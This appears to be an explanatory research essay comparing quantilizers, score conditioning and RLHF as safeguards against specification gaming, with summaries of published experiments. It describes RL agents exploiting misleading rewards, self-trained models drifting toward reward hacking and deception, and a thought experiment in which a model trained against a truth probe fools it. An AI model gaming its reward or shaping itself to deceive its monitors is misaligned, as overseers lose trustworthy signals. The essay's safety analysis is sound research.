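A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For a single answer, a developer can avoid training by drawing a thousand samples, scoring them and picking one of the best hundred at random. This is much harder when each of an agent's attempts takes a week and affects real customers.

#### When imitation is the better choice

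*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the proxy reward and an unknown remainder. It assumes that demonstrations are adequate, meaning the remainder averages at least −k across them. If the proxy can overestimate performance but never underestimate it, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

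If the proxy can also underestimate performance without limit, the guarantee fails. Suppose half the demonstrations are much better than their scores and the other half are worse by the same amount. The errors average zero, so the demonstrations look adequate overall, but the top tenth by score could come entirely from the overrated half. When the errors have no limit in either direction, only imitating all the demonstrations has a guarantee.

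Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for moving right, and the reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the trained agent fell over. In a pinball game, the agent scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat these agents on true performance in all three tasks.

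However, quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and only when they used the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence for staying close to demonstrations than for selecting the best of them.

### What happens when the model trains on its own outputs?

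A model that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore suggests letting it attempt tasks and adding the scored attempts to its training data. Korbak points out in a comment that the improvement then comes from access to the real environment and its rewards. If the model only imagined both and trained on the result, it would not change on average. So the model learns from the same source as in reinforcement learning and can find the same exploits.

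Marks acknowledges that reward hacking and deception could become normal for the model with enough of this training. One safeguard he suggests is to keep a fixed share of each dataset, such as half, as original human data. The four-answer example shows that this may not be enough. After one round of asking for the top tenth, the model writes C 80% of the time and D 20%. If the next dataset is half original answers and half the model's own, D makes up 11% of it, so the top tenth is all D.

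For a quantilizer, we can calculate how much original data is enough. If the model's own outputs make up a share s of the data, and s is smaller than q, no number of rounds can make an output more than (1 − s)/(q − s) times as likely as in the original data. With q at 10% and s at 5%, the limit is 19 times, and D settles at 38%. If s is 10% or more, there is no limit. As we saw, a fixed pass mark of 2 would keep D at 20%. The percentile version can keep improving because its pass mark rises, but the rising mark also moves it towards the scorer's errors.

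Marks's stronger point is that conditioning limits how fast harmful behaviour can spread. Suppose one answer in a million contains a harmful trick with a very high score. Asking for the top tenth can make the trick at most ten times as common in each round, so after three rounds it appears in at most one answer in a thousand. People may notice it and give it a lower score before it spreads further. With exponential tilting, a large enough reward could make the trick the usual answer in a single round. Marks admits that this advantage shrinks if harmful behaviour differs only slightly from good behaviour, since it might then appear suddenly.

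Fresh human judgements can also correct the scorer between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining of the reward model, with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base model each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far training could improve the model. Those experiments used RLHF, but restarting would help here too, because D would stay at 20% if each round selected the top tenth of the base model's own answers.

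### Is one model an agent and the other a simulator?

One concern about RLHF is that it could turn a predictor into an agent. Supporters of conditioning say their method avoids this by producing a *simulator*, which only predicts what various people would write. A simulator may write a dangerous character's lines without having that character's goals.

Critics answer that both methods produce a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training a network to copy human actions is also an established way to build agents. Critics also point to text-davinci-002, which lost variety without any reinforcement learning. That example is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning alone, but it is weak evidence about score conditioning because the model was trained to copy only top-rated answers.

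Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF in its early years, debated this question in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter argued that a conditioned model's outputs stay tied to a realistic picture of the world learned in pretraining, and that RLHF removes this safeguard. Christiano replied that supervised fine-tuning already produces almost all the differences the commenter had in mind. He said the claim felt like "kind of magical thinking" and that he didn't see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text.

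His objection is fair for supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning that goes well beyond them. Critics of the agent-simulator contrast can accept a simpler reason for preferring imitation. An imitator doesn't deliberately do what its demonstrators wouldn't, while a model trained with reinforcement learning may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward.

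Another commenter gave a thought experiment in which the training method matters even though the outputs are identical. Suppose a *truth probe* reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is being truthful. Developers use reinforcement to train one model to score well on the probe, then train a second model to copy the first one's text exactly. The commenter expects the probe to rate the first model as more truthful, because training shaped its internal activity to produce that rating. This is a good reason not to train a model against the tools that monitor it. It applies less directly to ordinary RLHF, where the reward depends only on the text.

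The same commenter argued that training on prediction, unlike training on reward, corrects a model that shifts its probabilities to serve some later goal, because the shift makes its predictions of real text worse. Putting a score in the prompt doesn't change this, since the score is just more text to condition on. The correction is weaker when the model trains on its own outputs, because earlier selection has already shaped the text it learns to predict. The correction also doesn't make the outputs safe, and supporters of conditioning concede that the highest-scoring outputs are a problem whichever method produces them.

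### What the experiments found

Quark, which marks each band of scores with its own token, is the closest thing to a direct test. In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 to avoid toxic text. In each round, they trained the model on all five bands, then collected new samples by conditioning on the top band's token. They also used a KL penalty and describe the method as a form of reinforcement learning.

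| | Original GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a toxic text among 25 attempts | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Quark reduced toxicity slightly more than PPO did and kept the text more fluent, but its text was no more varied. On prompts like those used in training, people judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On creative writing prompts, they judged Quark's less toxic in 15% and PPO's in 8%.

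When Lu and colleagues trained Quark on only the highest-scoring band, toxicity fell further, but the variety of word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43 and the text became much less fluent. Removing the KL penalty left variety unchanged, so the labelled examples from lower bands must be the main reason Quark's text stays varied. These results support score conditioning over fine-tuning on selected outputs, but they don't show that conditioning preserves more variety than reinforcement learning.

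A model trained this way can also write bad text on request. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens for the worst bands before releasing a model, which should make such text less likely but wouldn't erase what the model has learned.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used score labels from the start of training, putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. Their models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Asking for good text cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. In ten rounds of attacks by another language model, the labelled model stayed up to ten times less toxic than an ordinary one, but its toxicity scores kept rising, with no clear plateau. Its text was also slightly less varied.

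Labels introduced later worked less well. For leaks of personal information, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, while one that received them only in the second half of training scored 0.0018. The researchers also tried weighting each sentence by the exponential of its reward, the closest method in their study to Marks's third version. This reduced unwanted text only slightly and harmed general ability more than the labels did, but it matched or beat the labels on programming problems.

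These results don't show that labels are better than reinforcement learning. In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues say they also fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left the results out because they weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Better tuning might have made them competitive. They also judged the models with the same scorers that had labelled the training data, so they couldn't detect whether true quality fell while the proxy reward rose. Lu and colleagues used the same toxicity scorer for training and automatic testing, though their human comparisons provide a partial check.

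#### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

One objection to conditioning is that it makes learning harder, because the model has to learn what text looks like at every score, not just the best one. Recent results on much larger models weaken this objection. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate training documents on writing, expertise, accuracy and other qualities, then put one of five labels, from low to high, before each rated document.

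A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with labels on its mathematics and code documents, averaged 48.7 across the tests, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. On school mathematics problems, it scored 50.2, compared with 35.8. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, the gain nearly disappeared when the label was left out of the prompt, so it depended on asking for quality. Supervised fine-tuning produced smaller gains, averaging 0.8 to 1.7 points, perhaps because developers had already removed most of the poor examples.

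Cui and colleagues compared labels with ordinary text prediction, not with reinforcement learning, and they measured ability rather than safety or variety. Their results show that conditioning can work at a useful scale, but not whether it is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also have the feature that makes quantilizers attractive. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each answer's reward with its percentile among the base model's answers. The optimal policy for this reward raises the probability only of answers above a percentile set by β. These are the top 23% of answers when β is 0.1, the top 5% when it is 0.01, and the top 1% when it is 0.001.

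Under the tilting formula, this closely matches a quantilizer. If percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best answer's probability rises by a factor of 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))), which is almost exactly 1/β for small β. With β = 0.1, no answer can become more than about ten times as likely, the same limit as for a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of answers. An extremely high score gives an answer no extra advantage, because its percentile can't exceed 1. Whether a method satisfies the quantilizer bound therefore depends on how it weights scores, and both reinforcement learning and conditioning can use safe or dangerous weightings.

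### Which disagreements could experiments settle?

Marks proposes several tests, most of which researchers could run with ordinary resources. One repeats the experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where training too hard against a fixed reward model produced summaries that people disliked. Researchers would compare how quickly percentile conditioning and KL-penalised reinforcement learning lead to such summaries. Other tests use games with known exploits, such as a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that gives unlimited points. These would show whether conditioned agents find exploits later than reinforcement learning agents do, and whether the exploits spread slowly enough for people to intervene.

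A fair comparison would use the same base model and scorer for both methods, match them at the same proxy reward, and have an independent judge rate the outputs. Without that match, one method may look safer only because it selected less strongly for reward. Researchers could use the same runs to settle the dispute over variety by counting how many distinct good answers each method produces at equal quality. They could also carry out the truth-probe thought experiment, which needs only two models with closely matching outputs.

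The dispute about agents and simulators is harder to test. Researchers can change the requested score and check whether a conditioned model keeps pursuing the same outcome, which would count against the simulator view. But a model that stops pursuing the outcome might still behave differently once it is capable enough to recognise the test. Whether the base model is safe enough for a tenfold increase in its rarest mistakes depends on what the model is for, so a developer can't settle that question by comparing the two methods.
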